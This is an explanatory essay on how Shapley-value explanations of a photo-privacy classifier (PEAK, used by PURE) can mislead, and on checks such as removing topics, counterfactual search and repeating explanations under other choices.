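Showing evidence for each possible answer may also help. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared this approach with a standard AI recommendation and with an AI explanation alone. Participants who saw the evidence for each answer made better decisions than either other group, as measured by the Brier score, which penalises confident wrong answers heavily. They relied less on wrong recommendations than the group given a standard recommendation, and took about as long. The participants were laypeople, and experts might use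 the evidence differently.

PEAK mentions opposing topics only for Opposing and Weak photos, whose explanations had the lowest reported scores for understanding and satisfaction. If the result from *From Evidence to Decision* applies to photos, users may give lower ratings to the explanations that best help them notice a wrong label. Ayci and colleagues could test this by showing people some mislabelled photos, with explanations that either include or omit the opposing topics.

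Access to the underlying evidence might also help. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment with 208 people. Participants who said they relied heavily on the AI tended to use its explanations, while those who relied on it less were more likely to consult the source documents. This is only an association, and people who already distrust an AI may be more likely to check its sources.

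### Software that reads the prose

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to write SHAP-based explanations of forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. The same two models then stood in for lay readers as judges in five tasks. Across 2,730 judgments, the explanations didn't improve accuracy on any task.

In the first task, the judges estimated how far a forecast was from the true value by choosing one of four ranges. They were right 41.7% of the time when they had the inputs, the SHAP values and the forecasting model's usual error. When they also had the prose explanation, they were right 39.2% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This isn't surprising, since the prose only restated figures the judges already had.

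More worryingly, explanations made the judges worse at flagging forecasts as unreliable when the inputs were unlike the training data, apparently because the prose made strange inputs seem reasonable. Lukassen and colleagues also report that explanations raised confidence, and that text without useful content had the same effect. In the first task, however, mean confidence was 3.92 out of 5 with the prose and 3.81 with the same data alone, which was not a significant difference. Language models may react to explanations differently from people, so these results are weaker evidence about human readers than the experiments with people.

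### What PURE gained from PEAK

PURE uses PEAK's label and verdict, not its sentence, to decide whether it needs to ask its user. PURE also makes its own predictions from a photo's visual features and estimates how uncertain each one is. At an uncertainty threshold of 0.7, it decided 66% of the test photos with an accuracy of 0.963 and left the other 1,695 (34%) to the user.

In the combined system, PURE first sends these uncertain photos to PEAK. It accepts PEAK's decision only for pairs of verdict and class where PEAK's accuracy is above 85% and its accuracy on uncertain photos is within five percentage points of its accuracy on all photos. Ayci and colleagues applied these conditions to the training photos.

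| Verdict and class | Accuracy on all photos (%) | Accuracy on uncertain photos (%) | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant, public | 86 | 54 | No |
| Dominant, private | 88 | 86 | Yes |
| Opposing, public | 90 | 85 | No |
| Opposing, private | 56 | 55 | No |
| Collaborative, public | 98 | 91 | No |
| Collaborative, private | 93 | 91 | Yes |
| Weak, public | 80 | 70 | No |
| Weak, private | 72 | 73 | No |

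On the uncertain test photos, PEAK was 94% accurate for Dominant-private and 93% for Collaborative-private, so these two results held up on new data. The share of photos that PURE referred to the user fell from 34% to 23%, a reduction of 542 photos. The accuracy of the automatic decisions fell slightly, from 96.3% to 95.9%. These figures imply that about 37 of the 542 additional automatic decisions were wrong, or roughly one in 15. The user might have made some mistakes on those photos too.

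PEAK was equally accurate on uncertain photos in the two Collaborative groups, but under the second condition PURE rejected the public group because PEAK did even better on the other public photos. Accepting only private decisions has an advantage because a mistake then keeps a harmless photo private instead of exposing a sensitive one, though Ayci and colleagues don't give this as their reason.

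The table also shows that an explanation can sound confident when the decision is unreliable. For Dominant-public photos that PURE found uncertain, PEAK was right only 54% of the time, little better than chance, but a user would still read that the photo is public because of a single topic. The wording for Opposing photos is more cautious, yet PEAK classified 90% of the public ones correctly.

The paper doesn't make clear whether "private" in these results refers to PEAK's decision or to the photo's true label. If it refers to the decision, 56% for Opposing-private means that PEAK was wrong nearly half the time when it classified an Opposing photo as private. If it refers to the true label, PEAK correctly classified only 56% of the private Opposing photos. PURE needs the figure based on PEAK's decision, because it has no true label for a new photo.

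### Does the verdict add anything to the probability?

The verdicts clearly separate easier photos from harder ones. Weighted by group size, PEAK's accuracy in the table averages about 82% on all the uncertain training photos and about 90% on those in the two accepted groups. But PEAK's random forest also produces a probability for every photo, and PURE could have used that to select the reliable decisions. Ayci and colleagues don't report how the two methods compare.

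The probability might well work better, because it reflects the size of the topics' effects and the shares do not. Suppose the baseline probability of private is 0.50 and the absent topics contribute nothing. A photo with contributions of +0.04 and +0.03 has a probability of 0.57, and one with +0.24 and +0.18 has 0.92. Both are Collaborative, so PURE would accept both, even though the forest's probability for the first is close to 0.50.

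The verdict could still add information that the probability doesn't contain. A photo with contributions of +0.12 and +0.08 gets a probability of 0.70, and so does a photo with contributions of +0.45 and −0.25. The verdict is Collaborative for the first photo and Opposing for the second. If the forest makes more mistakes when its topics conflict, PURE would do better to accept the first decision and ask the user about the second.

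To test whether the verdicts help PURE beyond the forest's probabilities, the researchers could have PURE accept the 542 uncertain photos with the highest probability of being private, and compare the accuracy with the 93% it achieved using verdicts. They could also compare accuracy on Collaborative and Opposing photos with similar probabilities. If accuracy were the same for both groups, the verdict would not help PURE when the probability was already available.

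## What can the contributions not show, and how can a summary be checked?

PEAK's sentence can give the wrong reasons for a label even if its verdicts are useful to PURE. The sentence has all the weaknesses of the contributions it is based on, and grouping those contributions by topic fixes only a few of them. However, changing the inputs and running the classifier again reveals many of the errors.

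### Correlated features

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) describe the choice between conditional and independent averaging as a catch-22. Conditional averaging can credit features that the model ignores, and independent averaging runs the model on impossible cases.

Independent averaging can create impossible cases. Suppose a model has three features, and the third is always the product of the other two. If the first two are 2 and 3, the third must be 6, but independent averaging fills it in with values from other cases, such as −1. The model saw nothing like this in training, so its output there has little to do with what it learned, yet that output still affects the contributions.

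Conditional averaging avoids such inputs, but its results depend on which features someone chooses to list. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if features A and B are both present and 0 otherwise, and each feature is present half the time, independently of the other. The baseline is 1/4, and in a case with both features, each contributes 3/8. Now add a feature C that is always identical to B.

| | A | B | C |
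|---|---|---|---|
| Without the copy | 3/8 | 3/8 | |
| With the copy | 5/12 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The classifier's answers are the same as before, but A now has the largest contribution instead of tying for it. Kumar and colleagues point out that if B is a sensitive feature and C is a harmless one that happens to match it, two fairness audits of the same model can produce different figures.

If B and C are grouped into one topic and the calculation treats that topic as one player, the topic and A each get 3/8, as if the copy didn't exist. Grouping also combines credit that conditional averaging has spread over related features, and it avoids impossible combinations within a topic.

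This works only under certain conditions. The contributions of B and C add up to 1/3, so summing them doesn't correct the error. The related features also have to be in the same topic, and topics chosen by meaning often separate them. For example, PEAK treats People and Fashion as different topics, although many photos of people also show clothes.

Frye and colleagues proposed another remedy, averaging only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. C's contribution would then be zero if C were known to be a consequence of B. Kumar and colleagues object that the contributions then depend on how much the analyst knows about the causes.

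Giving credit to topics the classifier ignores is probably not PEAK's main problem. According to Kumar and colleagues, the tree method that uses training counts isn't set up to credit features that have no effect of their own, because the trees contain no information about features they don't test.

### What would happen if the feature changed?

A positive contribution does not show that more of the feature would raise the score further. Kumar and colleagues give a counterexample in which a model with one feature outputs $2 - (x-1)^2$, and $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average output is 0. A person with $x = 1$ gets 2, so the feature contributes +2. But 2 is the highest possible output, so any change to $x$ would lower it.

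Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this kind of failure extends to every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if it has local accuracy, meaning that its contributions add up exactly. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of one-feature terms, each feature's contribution depends only on its own term.

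Suppose someone wants to infer from the contributions whether a small increase in one feature would raise or lower the output. Let sensitivity be the chance of recognising a model whose output rises, and specificity the chance of recognising one whose output falls, each for the least favourable model. Then every rule for drawing the inference satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

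A coin toss already achieves equality, with 1/2 for each. No rule can therefore guarantee a better result than guessing.

A feature's contribution doesn't show how the score would change if the feature changed. For example, three lenders might score applicants on income alone. Each gives an applicant who earns 50 thousand a score of 0.6, and each has an average score of 0.4, so income contributes +0.2 in every case. Around 50 thousand, one lender's score rises with income, another's is flat and the third's falls. The averages can still be equal because the lenders also score very high and very low incomes differently. The contribution here is the applicant's score minus the average, so it can't distinguish the three lenders.

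The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around its current value, with some of the baseline cases lying outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this second assumption. Linear models don't, and for them the contributions do reveal the direction of the effect. A random forest doesn't strictly satisfy the assumption, because its output changes in steps, but the lender example works just as well with steps, so this does little to protect PEAK from the theorem's conclusion. Bilodeau and colleagues also extend the theorem to groups of features.

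Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical models, because a result about the least favourable model might not matter much in practice. In a family of very simple random models, the sign of the contribution disagreed with the direction of the local effect between a quarter and a half of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as a tenth of its range and recorded how the output changed.

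In almost all of these experiments, SHAP did little better than guessing, both at showing whether to raise or lower a feature and at showing whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Methods that examine only the neighbourhood of a case, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

The best defence of the contributions is that they describe the current prediction, not the effect of changing an input. Income did put the applicant 0.2 above the average, whatever would happen after a pay rise. Someone who wants to know about the pay rise can change the income and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues consider this kind of brute-force check for models with ten features whose output can't change faster than their inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the cases in which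 a 5% change in the features moves the output by over 1%, with no false alarms.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) starts from a reader who knows the prediction and what type of model produced it. Many models could fit that description. The paper counts an explanation as informative if it reduces them to a less complex set, meaning one whose models are less able to fit random labels. SHAP passes this test for shallow decision trees but not for trees of unlimited depth. Intuitively, a few averages barely constrain a tree that can give every small region its own output.

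This standard is demanding, and someone who only wants to know which topics moved a photo away from the average doesn't need to narrow down the whole forest. But Günther and colleagues are concerned with audits and legal rights, and they doubt that current methods would satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. They suggest that developers disclose how simple or robust the model is, or certify that an explanation also holds for similar cases. PEAK could do the latter by reporting whether a photo's verdict stays the same when its topic scores change slightly.

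### Credit for features that could not change the output

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have criticised Shapley values on logical grounds since *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the case's values guarantees the same output, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to some sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any one member were removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

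*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives the smallest example. Its model has two features, and the four combinations of their values are equally likely.

| | $x_2 = 0$ | $x_2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 0$ | −1/2 | 3/2 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | 1 | 1 |

In the case to be explained, both features are 1. The output is 1 whenever $x_1$ is 1, so $x_1$ is sufficient by itself and $x_2$ is irrelevant. The Shapley values show the opposite, with 0 for $x_1$ and 1/4 for $x_2$. The expected output is 3/4 if neither feature is known, 1 if only $x_1$ is known, and 5/4 if only $x_2$ is known. Revealing $x_1$ therefore adds 1/4 when it comes first and subtracts 1/4 when it comes second, which averages to 0. Revealing $x_2$ adds 1/2 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, which averages to 1/4.

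If these were two topics in a photo, $x_2$ would have a share of 1 and the photo would be classed as Dominant. The explanation would name $x_2$, which couldn't have changed the output, and leave out the other topic, which guaranteed it. The two features are independent, so correlation isn't the cause.

Later papers extend the result. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outscore relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. According to *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024), an irrelevant feature can have the largest score. Létoffé and colleagues also give examples with continuous models, so the problem doesn't depend on sudden jumps in the output. These papers prove that such models exist, but not how often a trained classifier behaves this way. *A Refutation* leaves the distribution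 of the affected functions to future research.

Shapley values and logical relevance measure different things, so I think a mismatch between them isn't a mathematical error, but the wording of a summary can still mislead. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that a feature can be crucial to a prediction and still get a value of zero, and that it is hard to see how such a value could be interpreted without misleading people. Learning $x_2$ first does raise the expected output from 3/4 to 5/4. But a sentence that says the output is 1 "because of" $x_2$ will make most readers think that a different $x_2$ could have changed the output.

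Relevance also depends on what counts as the same output. Suppose the output in the example is yes when the number is above zero and no otherwise. Then $x_2 = 1$ also guarantees a yes, so both features are relevant, and each has a Shapley value of 1/8 for the decision. Treating the decision as the output removes the conflict in this example, but not always, since the proof in *A Refutation* is about functions whose output is already yes or no.

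The critics have proposed corrected scores that keep Shapley's formula but replace the expected output $v(S)$ with 1 if the set $S$ is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. In the example, $x_1$ then gets a score of 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws solely to the old choice of $v$. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) describes two more scores that are positive for every relevant feature and zero for every irrelevant one.

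The corrected scores have a serious drawback for a summary like PEAK's because they are never negative. Adding features to a sufficient set can't make it insufficient. A program could use the scores to say which topics secured a label, but it could never write "even though" or mark a photo as Opposing.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the two kinds of score using their tool, nuSHAP. They ranked the features for 50 cases from each of ten tabular datasets and for 20 images of handwritten digits. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (a perfect match), agreement on the top five features averaged 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers, 0.37 for census data and 0.00 for the digits. (These figures come from ranking the SHAP values with their signs. Ignoring the signs changed most of them only a little.) The researchers conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the two tools, which is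 too strong a claim for the simpler datasets. For complex models, nuSHAP checks sufficiency only against a sample of cases, so a "guarantee" may fail outside the sample.

### When methods disagree

Data scientists often see conflicting explanations of the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on a prediction, and 21 had often found the results disagreed. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign. All but one thought the numbers were not comparable across methods. One interviewee recalled a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted for the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

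The researchers then compared six methods on tables, text and images. The methods disagreed more on text than on tables. Among the top 11 words, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP, which both work with patches of an image, agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two of the methods that score single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. Grouping pixels into patches may have increased agreement, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because the methods also differ in other ways.

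Practitioners had no good way to settle such conflicts. In 86% of the responses to a follow-up study, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Explanation methods can still disagree about which feature matters most. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares SHAP and LIME on a credit risk model. Across the test cases, the two methods share eight of their ten most important features, but the feature that LIME ranks first, owning a home, is eleventh for SHAP. The choice of method would therefore change a summary that names a single decisive factor much more than one that lists ten.

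The same method can also give different explanations for models that make the same prediction. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, made 93,510 comparisons between such models, using 24 datasets. In 35.4% of them, the rank correlation between the models' SHAP values was below 0.5. Explanations mostly agreed for models of the same type and differed mainly between types, such as trees and linear models. Two models rated one defendant high-risk, but the main factor was prior convictions in the tree model and age in the linear one.

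This is partly because a linear model can't represent interactions. Its contribution for education is the same whatever the person's experience, while a tree model can make the effect of one depend on the other. Thackshanaramana proves, under stated assumptions, that more data won't close the gap if the real relationship contains an interaction. Each explanation can then be correct about its own model, but the defendant would be wrong to take either as the reason people like them reoffend.

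Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which method is correct, because choosing a method means choosing which mathematical properties to keep. This seems right for two methods that use different baselines or treat unknown features differently. But the person who was refused the loan still needs to know what the lender's method measures.

### Models built to look harmless

Some disagreements are deliberate. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a developer can build a model that treats realistic cases differently from artificial ones, exploiting the impossible cases that independent averaging creates. Kumar and colleagues describe such a model as illegally discriminating between real people while its explanations make it look fair, because much of what the explanation method measures is the model's behaviour on people who couldn't exist.

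Later research hasn't removed the danger. Günther and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which developers could build a model together with explanations that always look harmless, and other work showing that explanations are hard to audit afterwards. An auditor with access to the model is in a stronger position than one who sees only its explanations, because they can change the sensitive feature in realistic cases and rerun the model to test how it treats the people it will be used on. Features that correlate with the sensitive one, and so can stand in for it, need the same test.

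Treating dependent features as one player also leaves fewer impossible cases to exploit. But whoever controls the topics can hide an influence more easily by splitting an embarrassing topic into parts too small to mention.

### A contribution is not a cause

An accurate explanation of a sound model can still mislead people about the world. Kaeberlein and Alikanhi (2025) give a clear example in *Reversing Causal Assumptions*. They collected 23,801 comments that American football fans posted on Reddit during games, and trained a small neural network to predict from each comment the fans' team's chance of winning at that moment. They then used SHAP, LIME and a simple removal method to measure each word's contribution to the prediction.

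Words such as "terrible" and "worst" in fans' comments lowered the predicted chance of winning, while "catch", "drive" and "kick" raised it. These contributions do not show that the comments affected the game. The researchers used them as evidence of how fans talk when their team is winning or losing. For example, they noticed that fans complained about hostile commentators when their team was doing well, and suggested that success makes fans defensive.

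Reversing the causal direction isn't always right either, because a third event may cause both the word and the probability. For example, a good catch improves a team's chances and also makes fans write "catch". The contributions fit all of these explanations equally well. They also come from an imprecise model, whose mean squared error was 0.074. Always predicting 50% would give an error of 0.083 if the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

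A large contribution from Child shows that the forest treats the topic as evidence that a photo is private, probably because of how the annotators labelled the training photos. It doesn't show that children make photos private, but that mistake is harder to notice because the explanation is plausible.

PEAK's contributions also cover only what happens after tagging. If Clarifai tags a doll as a baby, the forest receives a high score for Child, and TreeExplainer correctly identifies Child as the reason the photo was classified as private. Nothing in the calculation reveals the mistake. A user may notice the wrong tag in the explanation, but can't tell from it that a tag is missing. If Clarifai doesn't tag a passport on the table, the explanation omits the passport, just as it would if the passport had been tagged but hadn't affected the decision.

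### Remove a topic and run the classifier again

The most direct check is to remove the topic named in the sentence and see whether the label changes. In the two-feature example, changing $x_2$ leaves the output at 1, so one extra run shows that the supposedly dominant feature made no difference in this case.

The same check exposes the error in PEAK's sentence for the public photo whose only topic is Child. Removing Child would presumably lower the probability of private even further below 0.50 and leave the photo public, so Child can't be the reason the photo was classified as public.

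A topic's share doesn't predict whether removing that topic will change the label. Suppose the baseline is 0.50 and the topics' effects add up. One photo has contributions of +0.34 and +0.08, so it is Dominant, with a 0.92 probability of being private. Removing the dominant topic lowers the probability to 0.58, and the photo is still labelled private. Another photo has contributions of +0.04 and −0.03, so it is Opposing, with a probability of 0.51. Removing the +0.04 topic lowers the probability to 0.47, which changes the label.

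Removing one topic at a time can miss topics that share responsibility for a decision. For example, if either of two topics is enough for the classifier to label a photo private, removing only one won't change the label, so the program should also try removing combinations. With 20 topics, there are 1,350 ways to remove one, two or three, and a random forest can classify that many inputs quickly.

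The tester also has to decide what removal means. Setting a topic's score to zero represents a photo without the topic, while setting it to the average matches the baseline more closely. Either can produce a photo that couldn't exist, for example if People goes to zero and Fashion stays high. The change can also happen at several stages:

- Changing a topic's score tests only the forest.
- Deleting a tag and recalculating the topic scores also tests the topics.
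- Editing the photo and tagging it again tests the whole system.

Only a test on the edited photo can show that the Child topic came from a doll. Deleting Child from the forest's input instead would flip the label and seem to confirm that a child was the reason.

### Search for the smallest change that flips the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have led to a different decision. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025) presents DeX, a method for private photos. DeX edits a picture's embedding, the vector that represents it in a model called OmniBind, rather than the picture itself. Like CLIP, OmniBind places images and text in the same space, so a program can subtract the meaning of a phrase from an image.

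DeX starts with a vision-language model that describes the photo in detail. A language model reduces the description to short tags, such as "woman" or "romantic moment", and DeX forms every combination of up to three tags. Ten tags give 175 combinations. For a combination $c$, the edited embedding is

$$\hat{x} = x - e_c$$

where $x$ is the photo's embedding and $e_c$ is the direction from a neutral phrase, such as "a photo of object", to a phrase containing the tags, scaled to length 1. The privacy classifier then runs on $\hat{x}$. If the label changes from private to public, the combination is a candidate explanation.

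There can be many candidates, so DeX searches for those with the best trade-offs between a confident new label and a small change to the embedding. It then picks the three that differ most from each other. One explanation for a photo of a driving licence is "license, woman, issuing agency".

Baia and Cavallaro first tested whether subtracting a concept from an embedding removes it. When they subtracted "car" from the embedding of "a red car" and searched for matching images, they found a red object without a car. Removing a concept this way also removes related content. For example, subtracting "baby" from an image's embedding reduced its similarity to "one year old" but left its similarity to unrelated concepts mostly unchanged.

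DeX was compared with an earlier method, CounTEX, which draws on a fixed list of concepts. Both methods explained the same linear classifier, which was about 87% accurate on PrivacyAlert and 91% on VISPR.

| | DeX | CounTEX |
|---|---|---|
| Private photos with a successful flip, PrivacyAlert | 99.43% | Up to 100% |
| Private photos with a successful flip, VISPR | 92% | Up to 100% |
| Concepts changed at once | At most 3 | Often more than 50 |
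| Explanation tags that a separate tagger also found in the photo | 75–77% | 12–35% |

CounTEX flips the classifier's decision on every photo, but it changes almost every concept to do so, which explains very little. DeX names fewer concepts, and most of them are in the photo.

A flipped label is weak evidence if any disturbance would have caused it, so Baia and Cavallaro also added random noise to the embeddings. With 200 random attempts per photo, noise flipped the label of 22% of the private photos in PrivacyAlert and 46% of those in VISPR. When they counted only flips with a confidence of at least 0.7, the figures fell to 3% and 26%, while DeX's success rate stayed high. The explanations therefore look well supported for PrivacyAlert, but less so for VISPR.

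The linear classifier limits what the test can show. Because $e_c$ comes from the text alone, subtracting it from the input changes the log-odds by the same amount in every photo. Removing "baby" has the same effect whether the baby fills the picture or sits in a corner. The photo determines only which tags DeX tries and how large a change would flip the label. With a nonlinear classifier, the effect could vary with the rest of the scene.

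DeX also depends on its tags. In one failure, the description mentioned six people around a table, but the language model left "people" out of the tags, so DeX couldn't test the most likely reason. The search covers only private photos that the classifier labelled correctly, so it doesn't explain public labels or the classifier's mistakes.

Baia and Cavallaro's most useful finding is that the reasons photos were private varied much more in VISPR than in PrivacyAlert. They ran a topic model on all the explanations to find these reasons. In PrivacyAlert, the main theme was nudity, sexual content and intimate moments. The reasons in VISPR included documents, smartphones, cars with visible number plates and people at events. The exact topics depend on the topic model's settings, but the contrast fits their earlier experiment, in which adding nudity to a list of concepts greatly improved the detection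 of private photos in PrivacyAlert.

A classifier trained on PrivacyAlert may therefore have learned a narrow idea of privacy. No explanation of a single photo would reveal this, however accurate, because each would look reasonable. A developer could check for it with PEAK by counting which topics flip the label across thousands of photos.

### Repeat the explanation under other choices

The remaining check is to vary the choices that have no correct answer and see whether the verdict changes. The baseline is one such choice, and changing it also changes the question that the contributions answer. The usual baseline is the average output, but Kumar and colleagues point out that no real case may have that output. If PEAK used only public photos as its baseline, the contributions would explain why a photo differs from typical public ones, which is closer to what a user wants to know about a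 private label. A different verdict would then not mean that the original was wrong, but PEAK's sentence would need to include what the photo is compared with.

Changing the topics is a stricter test, since the user's question stays the same. If Garden and Nature are separate topics in one run and a single topic in another, a reason that appears in both runs doesn't depend on whether the two are separated. New topics require a new forest in PEAK, so a developer should also retrain the forest with the old topics to see how much of the change comes from retraining alone.

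Which models to compare depends on the purpose. Explaining a decision that PEAK made requires only the forest that made it. But a developer who wants to claim that a photo is private because of the child in it would want to find the same reason when using a logistic regression or a neural network. Agreement among ten forests would be weak support for that claim, because Thackshanaramana found large differences between types of model.

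Any comparison of explanations needs a measure of how much an explanation changes when someone repeats it without altering anything. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* calls this a noise floor. Replacing exact ages with ranges changed the SHAP values by more than the noise floor, although the predictions hardly changed. For LIME, most of the changes were no larger than the noise floor.

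The median of LIME's quality score stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 throughout, even when LIME's explanation changed. The score measures how well LIME's simple model fits the classifier near the case. A steady score therefore doesn't show that the explanation is stable, and checking that requires repeating the explanation.

PEAK calculates the same contributions each time for the same forest and settings, so a developer has to retrain the forest to measure how much the verdicts vary by chance. Suppose retraining with the same topics changes the verdict on one photo in five. If retraining with a new set of topics also changes one in five, the developer has learned nothing about the topics. If it changes half of them, the verdicts depend on the set of topics, and users should see results from more than one set.
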